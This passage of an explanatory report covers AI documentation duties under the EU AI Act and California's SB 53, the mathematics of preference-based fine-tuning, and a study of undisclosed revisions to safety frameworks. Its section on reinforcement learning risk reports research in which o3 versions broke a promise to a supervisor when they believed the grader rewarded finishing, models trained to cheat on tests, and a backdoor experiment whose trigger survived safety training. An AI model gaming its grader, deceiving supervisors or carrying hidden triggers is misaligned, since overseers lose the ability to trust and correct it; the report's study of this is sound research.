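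Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic stated in an amended filing to US securities regulators that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated research set in its own safety policy. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. METR's review may have prompted the announcement, but the timing alone does not show that it did. The filing presented a safety judgement to a new group of readers, the company's prospective investors.

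These reviews are closer than the cards to the outside audits that Mitchell and colleagues recommended. The reviewers could see confidential material and disagree in public. But the company controlled their access and decided how much of their evidence others could check.

### Documentation as a legal duty

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. Annex XI sets out the minimum contents, which include the model's tasks, design, training data, computing power and energy use. The Act exempts free and open-source models unless they pose systemic risk, so the requirement doesn't cover much of Hugging Face, where documentation is thinnest.

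Providers of models with systemic risk must also describe their evaluations and the results. A separate clause covers measures for internal or external adversarial testing, with red teaming as an example, and "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". Article 55 itself does not use the term "red teaming".

The clause combines all three practices that this report follows. A company documents how it attacked a model and how it changed the model's behaviour in the same part of the same file. That makes sense if the company fine-tunes a model to fix what its testers found. But the clause requires only a description of each, "where applicable", so a company could describe a week of testing and a round of fine-tuning without explaining whether one led to the other.

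The EU's voluntary code of practice turns these duties into two documents. The first, the Model Documentation Form, is a standard questionnaire that marks each item as intended for the authorities, for businesses that build on the model, or for both. Those businesses learn about the model's design and acceptable uses, for example, but only the authorities can ask how much computing power and energy it uses. Companies that sign the code keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after a model's release. Researchers can't read these versions, which would otherwise be an excellent record of how the practice changes.

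The second document, the Safety and Security Model Report, applies only to models with systemic risk. In it, the company argues to the AI Office that the risks are acceptable and describes how the model should behave, including which instructions should take priority and which requests it should refuse. The company publishes a summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may remove sensitive details.

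California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a transparency report when they release a new model or substantially modify an old one. Each report must list the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators.

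A developer can satisfy California's SB 53 by putting this information in a system card or model card. The law therefore gave a legal function to documents that laboratories already published. Anthropic's Mythos Preview card covers tests under the company's Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to comply with SB 53.

| Document | Who may read it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Annex XI documentation | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | Questions, orders and fines |
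| Model Documentation Form | The same authorities, on request; businesses that build on the model see the parts marked for them | Evidence that a company meets its duties |
| Safety and Security Model Report | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | Questions about whether the risks are acceptable, and possible enforcement |
| SB 53 transparency report | Anyone | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation |

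Under SB 53, large developers also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The public cannot obtain these through records requests. Still, SB 53 mostly gives officials and the public the same short account, whereas the European system lets officials see more than the public.

### Box-ticking and enforcement

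Critics of compulsory documentation worry that companies will fill in every section and learn nothing. The record on Hugging Face supports this worry. Thousands of pages there carried the "Model Card" label, but it had little effect on their contents, and most of the environmental sections came from a template. The basic SB 53 report could fit on one page and contain almost no information about safety.

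When designing their study, Bhat and colleagues first tried to judge how well each document covered a subject, but raters disagreed. They switched to asking whether the information was there at all, which raters could answer more consistently. A regulator has the same problem, because it can easily prove that a section is missing, but a company can dispute any claim that the section is poor. Duties that are easier to enforce are therefore more likely to reward box-ticking.

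The law adds consequences for dishonesty. Mitchell and colleagues had to rely on the writers of a model card to be truthful. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the EU can fine a provider that gives the Commission incorrect or misleading information when it requests information. Authorities can also demand documents that a company would not choose to write.

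This gain has limits. California's law exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. An honest underestimate is therefore no offence, and disputes like the one between METR and Anthropic will still need expert reviewers. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, the maximum for one violation is small:

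*$1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.2% of annual revenue*

Liability could also make companies more guarded. The smile detector's card was useful partly because its writers volunteered what they had not tested, and lawyers may advise a company against doing that. But a regulator that can ask follow-up questions depends less on what a company volunteers. On balance, the European documents seem more likely to improve safety than a public form alone, if the AI Office reads them critically.

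The law also enforces only what legislators chose to list. Neither Annex XI nor SB 53 requires a developer to report performance by group. Annex IV of the EU Act keeps that requirement for "high-risk" systems in areas such as hiring, education and credit, whose providers must document accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom they intend the system to be used. This comparison is possible because the intended use is known, as it was for the smile detector. But the requirement has not yet taken effect. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed the rules to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others.

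## Preference-based fine-tuning and its changing purposes

Annex XI of the EU AI Act calls for developers to describe their "alignment and fine-tuning", but a description of the method may reveal little about its purpose. Developers can use the same procedure to make a chatbot more helpful, more cautious or more acceptable to a government, depending mainly on what they ask the judges to prefer.

### From comparisons to a trained model

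The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the basic procedure into three steps. Developers prepare a language model that can follow a user's questions, fit a reward model to comparisons of its answers, and train the language model to score well on the reward model.

The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into one number. Developers fit it with the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians use to rank items from pairwise contests:

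*probability that A is preferred to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))*

Here *e* is about 2.718. If A has a reward of 1.5 and B has 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, so the reward model predicts that about 73 of 100 judges would choose A. Equal rewards give 0.5.

Training adjusts the rewards to make the judges' choices as probable as possible. The error for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the judge's choice. In this example the error is 0.31 if the judge chose A and 1.31 if the judge chose B, so the less probable choice moves the rewards more.

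The reward model's prediction of which answer a judge will prefer depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. Adding 10 to both rewards would leave every prediction the same, so a reward of 1.5 does not mean that an answer is good. If both answers are dangerous, the judge still has to pick one, and the reward model is trained to give that one the higher reward.

In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model only approximates what judges want. If developers push too hard, the language model finds answers that score well but that people dislike, a problem called over-optimization. Developers limit it with a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

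*training objective = average reward − β × drift*

Drift is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old model's. Developers choose β, the penalty for each unit of drift.

Suppose a model can give only two answers to a prompt and starts by giving each half the time. Answer A has a reward of 1.5, answer B has 0.5, and β is 0.5.

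| How often the model gives A | Average reward | Drift | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 88% | 1.38 | 0.33 | 1.22 |
| 100% | 1.50 | 0.69 | 1.15 |

The best result is for the model to give answer A 88% of the time. Without the penalty, it would give answer A every time. A higher β would keep the rate closer to 50%.

### The same answers under two guidelines

A user writes that they have lost the key to their garden shed and asks how to pick the padlock. One answer gives detailed steps, and the other refuses and suggests a locksmith.

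Two developers each show this pair to 100 judges. The first developer's guideline is to choose the answer that best helps the user with their request, and the second's is to choose the answer less likely to help a burglar. Both developers start with a model that gives each answer half the time, and both use a β of 0.5. The figures are invented.

| | Helpfulness guideline | Safety guideline |
|---|---|---|
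| Judges who choose the detailed answer | 73 | 27 |
| Reward for the detailed answer | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Reward for the refusal | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Predicted probability that a judge prefers the detailed answer | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| How often the trained model gives the detailed answer | 88% | 12% |

Two developers could use identical code and both truthfully report that they had aligned a model with human preferences. An outsider would need each project's labeling guideline to tell the two apart.

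An accident at OpenAI in 2019 shows how effectively preference-based fine-tuning can train a model to produce what people rate lowest. Researchers were training a model to continue pieces of text, and had told judges to give very low ratings to anything sexually explicit. A coding error reversed the sign of the reward, and the model trained overnight while the researchers slept. By morning it was writing fluent text that was nearly all sexually explicit.

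Some developers use both guidelines at once. For its Llama 2 chat models in 2023, Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. It used the safety score when a prompt looked risky or an answer's safety score fell below a threshold, and the helpfulness score otherwise. The purpose of the training therefore depended on the threshold as well as on the judges.

### Goals that are hard to write down

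Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published the main early demonstration of preference-based training in 2017. They were addressing a problem in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error to maximize a reward. Someone normally has to write the rule that assigns the reward, which is difficult for many goals, and a bad rule can produce behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted. The researchers connected this problem to wider worries about AI systems whose objectives differ from people's.

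A backflip, for example, is hard to define in a formula but easy to recognise. In one experiment, a person watched pairs of short videos of a simulated one-legged robot and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned the move from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Software also learned to play Atari games by the same method.

OpenAI applied the method to language models in 2019. A year later, its researchers trained models to summarize Reddit posts, and judges preferred the results to summaries written by people. The researchers also found that training too hard against the reward model eventually made the summaries worse.

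The judges' task had changed, though the equations were nearly the same. Two people watching the robot will probably agree on whether it landed a backflip, but they may disagree on whether a summary should be complete or short, and neither has to be wrong.

### Assumptions from games and machines

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the ideas behind this shift. The *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 held that people should judge a choice by how good or bad its outcomes are and how probable they are. Jeremy Bentham later argued that everything in life could be weighed this way, and in 1931 the philosopher Frank Ramsey's work made the idea quantitative. The mathematics of reinforcement learning came largely from control theory, the engineering of systems such as circuits and robots, where success has a clear definition.

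By the time these traditions met in RLHF, developers had inherited several assumptions:

- People have preferences.
- It is possible to measure all of them with numbers.
- A higher score means better behaviour.
- A best solution exists.

These assumptions are reasonable for a robot that must use as little energy as possible, but Lambert and colleagues argue that they are much weaker for conversation. People's preferences change over time, while the mathematics requires the same situation to earn the same reward. Some economists point out that people have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want one, and a single click records only one of these preferences. Other researchers doubt that preferences exist as stable things, and see them as a convenient way to summarize habits, duties and social pressure.

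Despite this criticism, RLHF can still improve a product with a crude measure, and the Bradley–Terry formula allows for some disagreement by predicting probabilities instead of certain choices. But the formula gives each answer a single reward for everybody. If half the judges strongly prefer a frank answer and half strongly prefer a gentle one, the reward model will rate the two as equal, just as it would if no judge had a preference.

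Early supporters thought the method could serve any set of values. Lambert and colleagues quote a 2018 paper by Jan Leike and others, which called the approach "agnostic to the ethical paradigm" as long as people supplied enough feedback. The equations are agnostic in this way, as the padlock example shows, so whoever builds the application must decide whose preferences count and how to weigh them.

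Researchers often leave that decision unstated. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviewed 281 papers on language technology from 2022 to 2025 that dealt with socially desirable AI behaviour. Annotators read each title and abstract and labelled what the researchers were trying to align. The most frequent label was "underspecified". In 75 papers, alignment meant optimizing for preferences, and the values behind those preferences usually entered only through people's ratings. Some papers may have been clearer in the main text, but the finding fits Kirk and colleagues' description of alignment as an empty signifier.

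### From hard goals to useful assistants

OpenAI's InstructGPT, published in early 2022, turned the method into a general way to make language models follow instructions. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs. According to Lambert, the reward model learned from 33,000 prompts, and the final stage used 31,000.

Judges preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Fine-tuning even the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. This was a strong commercial argument for fine-tuning, because a little extra training could do more for users than making a model 100 times larger.

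OpenAI had screened the contractors, partly by checking how often their rankings agreed with its own researchers'. Even so, the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. OpenAI acknowledged in its paper that the model had learned the preferences of these contractors, who worked under its instructions, rather than human values in general.

The instructions also changed within the project. OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. This resembles the padlock example, except that one company used both guidelines on the same model.

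InstructGPT produced less toxic output than GPT-3 when researchers asked for respectful text, but more when they asked for toxic text, because it was better at following instructions. This is the gap Khlaaf describes between doing what people want and avoiding harm.

ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and OpenAI said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with small differences in data collection. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe the two benefits that made the method a default part of training. If judges consistently reward harmless behaviour, the model becomes more likely to produce it. Feedback on helpfulness makes an erratic model much easier to use, at moderate cost.

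### Harmlessness and AI judges

In April 2022, Anthropic separated these aims by collecting one set of crowdworker comparisons for helpfulness and another, from red teaming, for harmlessness. The two aims conflicted because a model can always avoid harm by refusing, and models trained mainly on harmlessness comparisons tended to become evasive. Larger reward models were better at learning from both sets at once.

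In December Anthropic replaced the human judges of harmlessness with a language model, in a method it called Constitutional AI. Researchers wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution". A model answered harmful prompts, criticised its own answers against a principle and rewrote them, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the rewrites. Next, a model compared pairs of answers using the principles, and these comparisons replaced crowdworkers' choices about harm, while people still judged helpfulness.

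The change reduced the need for people to read disturbing text. It also made the standard easier to inspect, because a list of principles is easier to understand than the pattern behind thousands of clicks. Human judgement now came earlier, when the principles were drafted, and the few people who drafted them had more influence than hundreds of judges.

Dung and Mai note that AI feedback can work even when the model giving feedback and the model learning from it began as the same model. This makes the method cheap, but it also creates a new difficulty. If the model being trained doesn't recognise a kind of harm in its own answers, the copy giving feedback may not recognise it either.

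### A cheaper method for outsiders

RLHF remained awkward for small teams because they had to train a separate reward model and run a reinforcement learning algorithm that was easy to get wrong. In May 2023 researchers at Stanford University proposed direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs neither.

DPO rests on a mathematical shortcut. The objective with the drift penalty has an exact solution:

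*new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(reward ÷ β)*

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Turned around, the solution gives the reward in terms of how much the probability has changed:

*reward = β × ln(new probability ÷ starting probability) + a constant*

The constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from another. A developer can therefore put the probabilities directly into the formula and train the language model on the comparisons. In the padlock example, the detailed answer rose from 50% to 88% and the refusal fell from 50% to 12%. The logarithms of these two ratios of new to old probability differ by about 2, and multiplying by the β of 0.5 gives 1, the original difference in rewards.

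Lambert recalls that no clearly influential model used DPO for several months after its release, until developers found that it needed a lower learning rate, meaning smaller steps in training. Two models, Zephyr from Hugging Face and Tülu 2 from the Allen Institute for AI, then made it popular among developers of open models. By the end of 2023, in Lambert's account, preference training had become a basic requirement for releasing a good model.

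Zephyr also shows how much the purpose of preference-based fine-tuning could change. Its developers used comparisons made by GPT-4 instead of paying human judges, and training took a few hours. They presented the work as alignment but stated that they were concerned with helpfulness and had not considered whether the model gave harmful or illegal advice. A procedure that began partly as a response to fears about misdirected AI was now being used to make a chatbot helpful, with safety left for later. The change is easy to see in this case because the developers said what they had left out.

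### The feedback business

Human comparisons are expensive. According to Lambert, open groups could not afford data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million. Meta collected more than a million comparisons for Llama 2. Companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI recruit and manage the people who produce such data, and in June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI.

A laboratory that hires a vendor has to turn its aims into instructions that thousands of annotators can follow quickly. It also needs a way to check the labels it receives, and agreement between annotators is easy to measure. Both needs favour what Kirk and colleagues call prescriptive rules, under which disagreement counts as error. A vendor paid for consistent labels has little incentive to report that annotators disagree for good reasons.

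Judges' habits can also shape the model. Models trained on preferences often write answers that are too long, and Lambert lists this length bias among the method's known problems. A judge with two minutes to compare two medical answers may reasonably assume the longer one is more thorough. The reward model then learns to reward length, although no guideline required it.

The work has since become more specialised. Vendors such as Mercor hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to write difficult problems, sample solutions and rubrics. A rubric lists the points that a good answer to a given prompt should contain, and a language model can then score many answers against it. The experts decide what counts as a good answer, but they may never compare two answers themselves.

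### When the state writes the guideline

China's 2023 rules for generative AI services require providers that label data during development to write clear, specific and workable instructions, train their labellers and check samples of the labelling. The rules also require AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

Under the 2024 technical standard that sets minimum numbers of keywords and test questions, companies are to write separate rules for "functional" labelling, which concerns the quality of answers, and "safety" labelling, which concerns a list of 31 risks. The list includes risks that would be familiar to a Western laboratory, such as discrimination and violations of privacy, and political ones, such as incitement to subvert state power.

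The 2024 standard also requires at least one reviewer to approve each safety label, whereas companies need only check samples of functional labels. Nobody may both label and review in the same task. The standard's distinction between functional and safety labels is a close official counterpart to the two guidelines in the padlock example.

In April 2025 China published a national standard on the security of data labelling for generative AI, GB/T 45674-2025, which took effect that November. It covers labelling tools, rules and workers, and how results are checked. The standard is recommended, not mandatory, but companies that have to register a public chatbot have good reason to follow it. "Data labelling" in these texts includes much more than preference comparisons, so they do not regulate RLHF specifically. But they do give the state access to labelling instructions, which laboratories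 elsewhere usually keep private.

The United States has used its buying power instead. An executive order of July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under these principles, developers should not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's output. The order does not specify how companies should instruct their judges, but a company that wants federal contracts has to consider it when writing the instructions. Chinese and American officials want different answers from chatbots, but both treat the shaping of a model's behaviour as a political matter, a concern Christiano's team did not have when training a simulated robot to do a backflip.

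### Checkable answers and written principles

By 2026, human comparisons were only one source of reward. For mathematics and programming, developers increasingly used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether the answer is correct or the code passes its tests.

| What provides the reward | What it suits | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| People who compare answers | Tone, clarity and tact | Judges may prefer answers that are long or flattering |
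| A model that applies written principles or a rubric | Large numbers of answers that need some judgement | The model may misread a principle or miss what it leaves out |
| A program that checks the answer | Mathematics, code and other tasks with a definite result | Cheating earns the full reward if it passes the check |

No public figures show how leading laboratories divide their training among these sources, and the split depends on whether one counts examples or computing power. Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, used about a million preference pairs but only about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers, according to Lambert. But reinforcement learning uses far more computing power per prompt, because the model has to write many long attempts at each problem.

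Lambert estimates that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used 147,000 hours of chip time on reinforcement learning for its R1 model, about 5% of the 2.8 million hours it used to train the base model. Most of the reinforcement learning time went to problems with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning's share of training has grown since then. Several developers now train separate specialist models, each with extensive reinforcement learning in its own field, then train one final model to imitate them. Nvidia and DeepSeek have each used more than ten specialists for a single model.

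Written principles have also become more important for safety. In late 2024 OpenAI described deliberative alignment, a method in which a model learns the text of the company's safety policies and reasons about them before it answers. Anthropic continued to develop its constitution. Preference comparisons still matter for a chatbot's manner, but developers rely on them less for the safety training that gave RLHF its reputation as a safety method.

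### Reinforcement learning as a source of risk

In 2017, researchers hoped that learned rewards would keep software from pursuing the wrong goal. Some safety researchers now study whether training on rewards makes models pursue the reward itself instead of the intended goal.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model, a checking program or a monitor. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that pursues the grader's reward and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

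To separate them, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of the same model to hold opposite beliefs. One copy learned from invented documents that the grader rewards finishing a task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A large difference between the copies means that beliefs about the grader guide the behaviour.

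The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. This run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

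The late version broke the promise at about the same high rate before it learned anything from the documents, so the striking result is the drop to 9%. This drop suggests that the model's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. The documents also drew attention to honesty in general, which Højmark and colleagues suspect lowered some of the rates.

A second test, less dramatic but broader, covered 14 sets of coding tasks. Later versions increasingly followed the programming style the grader supposedly preferred, rather than the styles attributed to users or developers. When the documents gave conflicting preferences for two parties other than the grader, the results changed little during training. This makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents.

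Training a model to cheat seems to strengthen the tendency. The team also compared gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the version trained to cheat.

On December 4, 2026, the blogger vigji reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the same test did not show the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on checkable answers. One course project on a different model cannot overturn the o3 result, but it is a good reason not to assume that every such training run produces reward-seekers.

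Other researchers are trying to explain when traits spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In a simplified form, with no other influences, it reads:

*change in a trait's average = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward*

Covariance measures how much two things rise and fall together. Suppose a model writes 100 answers, half in a confident tone. Thirty of the confident answers are correct, and 20 of the others are. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If training makes each answer more common in proportion to its reward, the next batch will resemble the 50 correct answers, 30 of which are confident. The share of confident answers rises from 50% to 60%, although the reward depends only on correctness.

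The researchers first tested the idea on a very small artificial model, with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. They kept the reward the same and varied only how strongly a trait correlated with good actions. Traits that correlated positively with reward became more common, and those that correlated negatively became rarer.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a general framework for measuring such pressures. Teun van der Weij wrote it with colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, including reward-seeking. An earlier piece, *Physics of RL*, used a toy model to reach a similar hypothesis.

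If developers spread 10,000 training attempts over 100 kinds of task, a trick that works for only one kind has about 100 chances to be rewarded, while the habit of working out what the grader favors may be rewarded in all 10,000. Developers normally add variety to stop a model from learning narrow tricks, so encouraging this broader habit would be an unwelcome side effect.

These studies mostly concern training on checkable tasks, so they are not direct evidence against training on human feedback. But a reward model also grades outputs, so a chatbot that learns to score well with one could have the same problem.

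### The case for a method that companies wanted

Christiano defended RLHF in a 2023 essay, after ChatGPT made it famous. He argued that researchers needed a working method for tasks people can judge before they could tackle tasks people cannot judge. He also argued that companies would probably have adopted something similar soon anyway. Others in the field thought that safety researchers had mainly helped make AI products more profitable and so sped up a dangerous race.

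The "safety tax", an idea that Dung and Mai discuss, helps explain why the defence is persuasive. The tax is whatever a developer gives up to make a system safer, often some of its performance. The larger the sacrifice, the more developers will avoid making it. RLHF also improved the product, so developers built the software, hired the judges and learned how to run the training. When Anthropic wanted to train for harmlessness, it could use the same setup with a different guideline.

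Companies get this benefit without a trade-off only when the more helpful response is also the safer one. A developer who follows a safety guideline that makes its chatbot refuse to discuss padlocks loses some customers. Widespread use of preference-based fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that developers are accepting such losses for safety.

Using preference-based fine-tuning also does not prove that a model is safe. Dung and Mai cite an experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who deliberately gave language models a "backdoor", a particular phrase in the prompt that would trigger bad behaviour. RLHF, fine-tuning on good examples and training against attacks together did not always remove it. Judges can only mark down behaviour that they see, and the models behaved well until the phrase appeared.

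## Measuring change between published versions

One way to avoid comparing different kinds of evidence is to take successive versions of the same document and count what changed.

Safety frameworks suit this method well. These policies set out which capabilities a developer will test for, which results would count as dangerous, and how the developer will respond. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and had reached version 3.4 by July 2026.

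A revision can change what a test result means for release decisions, even if the test stays the same. Under Meta's 2025 framework, the company would not release a model that its evaluations placed at "high" risk. Under the 2026 version, it can deploy such a model if it has strong evidence that safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

### Coding a revision

Meta listed that change in its change log. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often developers disclose such changes. Zhu collected 43 versions of safety frameworks from twelve developers, seven of which had published at least one revision. The main analysis traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

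A commitment is any statement that binds the company to a practice, however weakly, from "must" down to "may". For each pair of versions, the coder looks for every commitment from the earlier version in the newer one, then looks for commitments that appear only in the newer one. The coder gives each commitment one of six codes.

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Kept | The commitment has the same force, even if the wording or position differs |
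| Strengthened | The company has bound itself more tightly |
| Weakened | The company has bound itself less tightly, or more tightly in one respect and less in another |
| Removed | The newer version has no counterpart |
| Moved | The commitment survives only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations |
| Added | The earlier version had no counterpart |

Every code except "kept" records a material change. A change is material if it affects the commitment's scope, its trigger, who acts, how strongly it binds the company, what the company discloses, or what follows from a result. For example, Microsoft first promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, then changed this to at least every twelve months, which Zhu coded as weakened.

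The coder then asks whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. The account may be a change log, an announcement or a redline, which is a copy with every edit marked. If the reader would learn both, the coder labels the change "announced". If the account mentions the commitment or its general class but not the direction or substance of the change, the label is "partly announced". Otherwise the label is "silent".

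These codes give two versions of what Zhu calls the silent revision rate:

*strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes*

*lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes*

### One revision at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind updated its Frontier Safety Framework from version 2.0 to version 3.0 in September 2025 and described the revision in a blog post. Zhu found 32 material changes, of which 8 were announced, 11 were partly announced and 13 were unannounced.

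*strict rate = (13 + 11) ÷ 32 = 0.75*

*lenient rate = 13 ÷ 32 ≈ 0.41*

None of the 17 changes that weakened, removed or moved a commitment was fully announced. The eight announced changes strengthened three commitments and added five new ones.

DeepMind only partly announced a change to its definition of dangerous capability in AI that speeds up AI research. In version 2.0, a model reached the first danger level if it substantially accelerated progress, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". DeepMind wrote that it had "sharpened" its definitions of capability levels, so a reader could tell which part of the document had changed, but not that a number had been removed.

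The "2x" was only an example, so DeepMind could argue that little had changed. Another edit to the same definition is harder to dismiss, because it narrowed the level from a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate research this much to one that "has been used" to do so. A test before release can show what a model could do, but the new wording seems to require that the acceleration has already happened.

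### Totals across developers

Eight of the twelve pairs came with an account from the developer. These eight pairs contain 392 material changes, of which 64% were silent on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one. The two figures differ so much because developers often described a group of changes without identifying each one.

The other four pairs belong to xAI, which published no account of its revisions. Zhu leaves them out of both rates. Counting xAI's 88 changes as silent would raise the rates to 71% and 43%.

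Five of Zhu's categories correspond roughly to the five questions that define a practice's meaning. The percentages again leave out xAI.

| Question | Zhu's category | Material changes | Silent, strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is examined? | Scope of evaluation | 30 | 46% |
| Who does the work? | Involvement of third parties | 20 | 59% |
| What counts as a result? | Triggers and thresholds | 69 | 60% |
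| Who receives it? | Disclosure | 47 | 69% |
| What follows from it? | Consequence of a result | 60 | 53% |

The numbers are too small to rank the categories, but they show that developers revised their answers to all five questions. For example, OpenAI promised in the first version of its framework to "continue to enable external research and government access". In the second version, only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation remains, and OpenAI did not include this change among the twelve items in its change log.

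Of the 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs, 75% weakened, removed or moved a commitment. That figure excludes 173 additions, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. Including all the additions lowers the share to 48%. A framework can lose several old commitments and gain more demanding new ones, so the 75% does not show that frameworks became weaker overall.

Developers also disclosed weakened commitments less often than strengthened ones. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were undisclosed, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu thinks this fits decoupling better than structural secrecy. Decoupling is a gap between the rules an organization displays and the work it does. In structural secrecy, specialization keeps any one part of an organization from seeing the whole.

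### How far to trust the figures

Zhu was the only human who coded the commitments, and also wrote the rules, knew the hypothesis and made the final decisions. Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first pass and did all the repeat coding used to check it. Agreement among these coders shows that the rules give fairly consistent results, but models from one family may make the same mistakes. Anthropic is also one of the companies in the study, and its two revisions supply 165 of the 392 changes. There is no sign that Claude's coding favoured Anthropic, but human coders or another company's models would have been a better check.

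The models' codes mostly matched on how a commitment had changed, but less so on whether the developer had disclosed the change. Two Claude models coded a sample of 50, and their agreement with the final codes on disclosure was only about 0.6, where 1 is perfect and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even a tentative conclusion. Nearly all of the disagreements on disclosure were over whether a change was announced or partly announced.

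The choice between the strict and lenient readings matters most when comparing weakenings with strengthenings. On the lenient reading, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent, a difference that chance could easily explain. The gap on the strict reading therefore comes almost entirely from partly announced changes.

The coding rules may have widened the gap between how often developers announce strengthened commitments and how often they announce weakened ones. If a developer writes that it has strengthened a group of commitments, the strengthened ones count as announced, while any that were weakened count as only partly announced. This rule is reasonable, because the developer's statement would mislead readers about the weakened ones. But a gap produced this way is weaker evidence than a finding that developers leave weakenings out altogether.

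The lenient rate was also unstable, falling from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed codes, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Both rates were lower when Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments, at 49% (strict) and 20% (lenient). Developers clearly leave many changes out of their accounts, but the exact percentages are less certain.

Eight pairs are too few to show which kind of account works best. Accounts in continuous prose had a strict rate of 70% and itemised lists had 61%, a difference that could be due to chance. The rate tended to be lower when developers listed more items, but this pattern nearly disappeared after allowing for the number of changes each developer had to report.

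Redlines mark every edit, so they score zero by construction. Anthropic published redlines for five revisions, and Zhu checked the one from version 3.0 to 3.1. It marked all five material changes, two of which a reader relying only on Anthropic's two written summaries would have missed on the strict reading. But even a complete redline doesn't show which edits matter, and Anthropic did not publish one for its largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0. Zhu recommends that the law require a list of every material change. Neither SB 53 nor the EU code of practice requires one.

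Two people can cite the same version number and mean different commitments, because developers sometimes replace a file without changing its version label. This happened nine times. Most of the edits were trivial, but two in Meta's version 1.1 were material. One removed the words "match or" from the description of the models the framework covers, which narrowed it to models that exceed current capabilities.

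### An index with a changing yardstick

The Foundation Model Transparency Index takes a broader approach. It scores companies on how much they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. Each of its 100 indicators is a yes-or-no question, such as whether a company discloses the wages it pays the people who prepare its training data. Average scores rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. (The last figure is 40.69, so some summaries give 41.)

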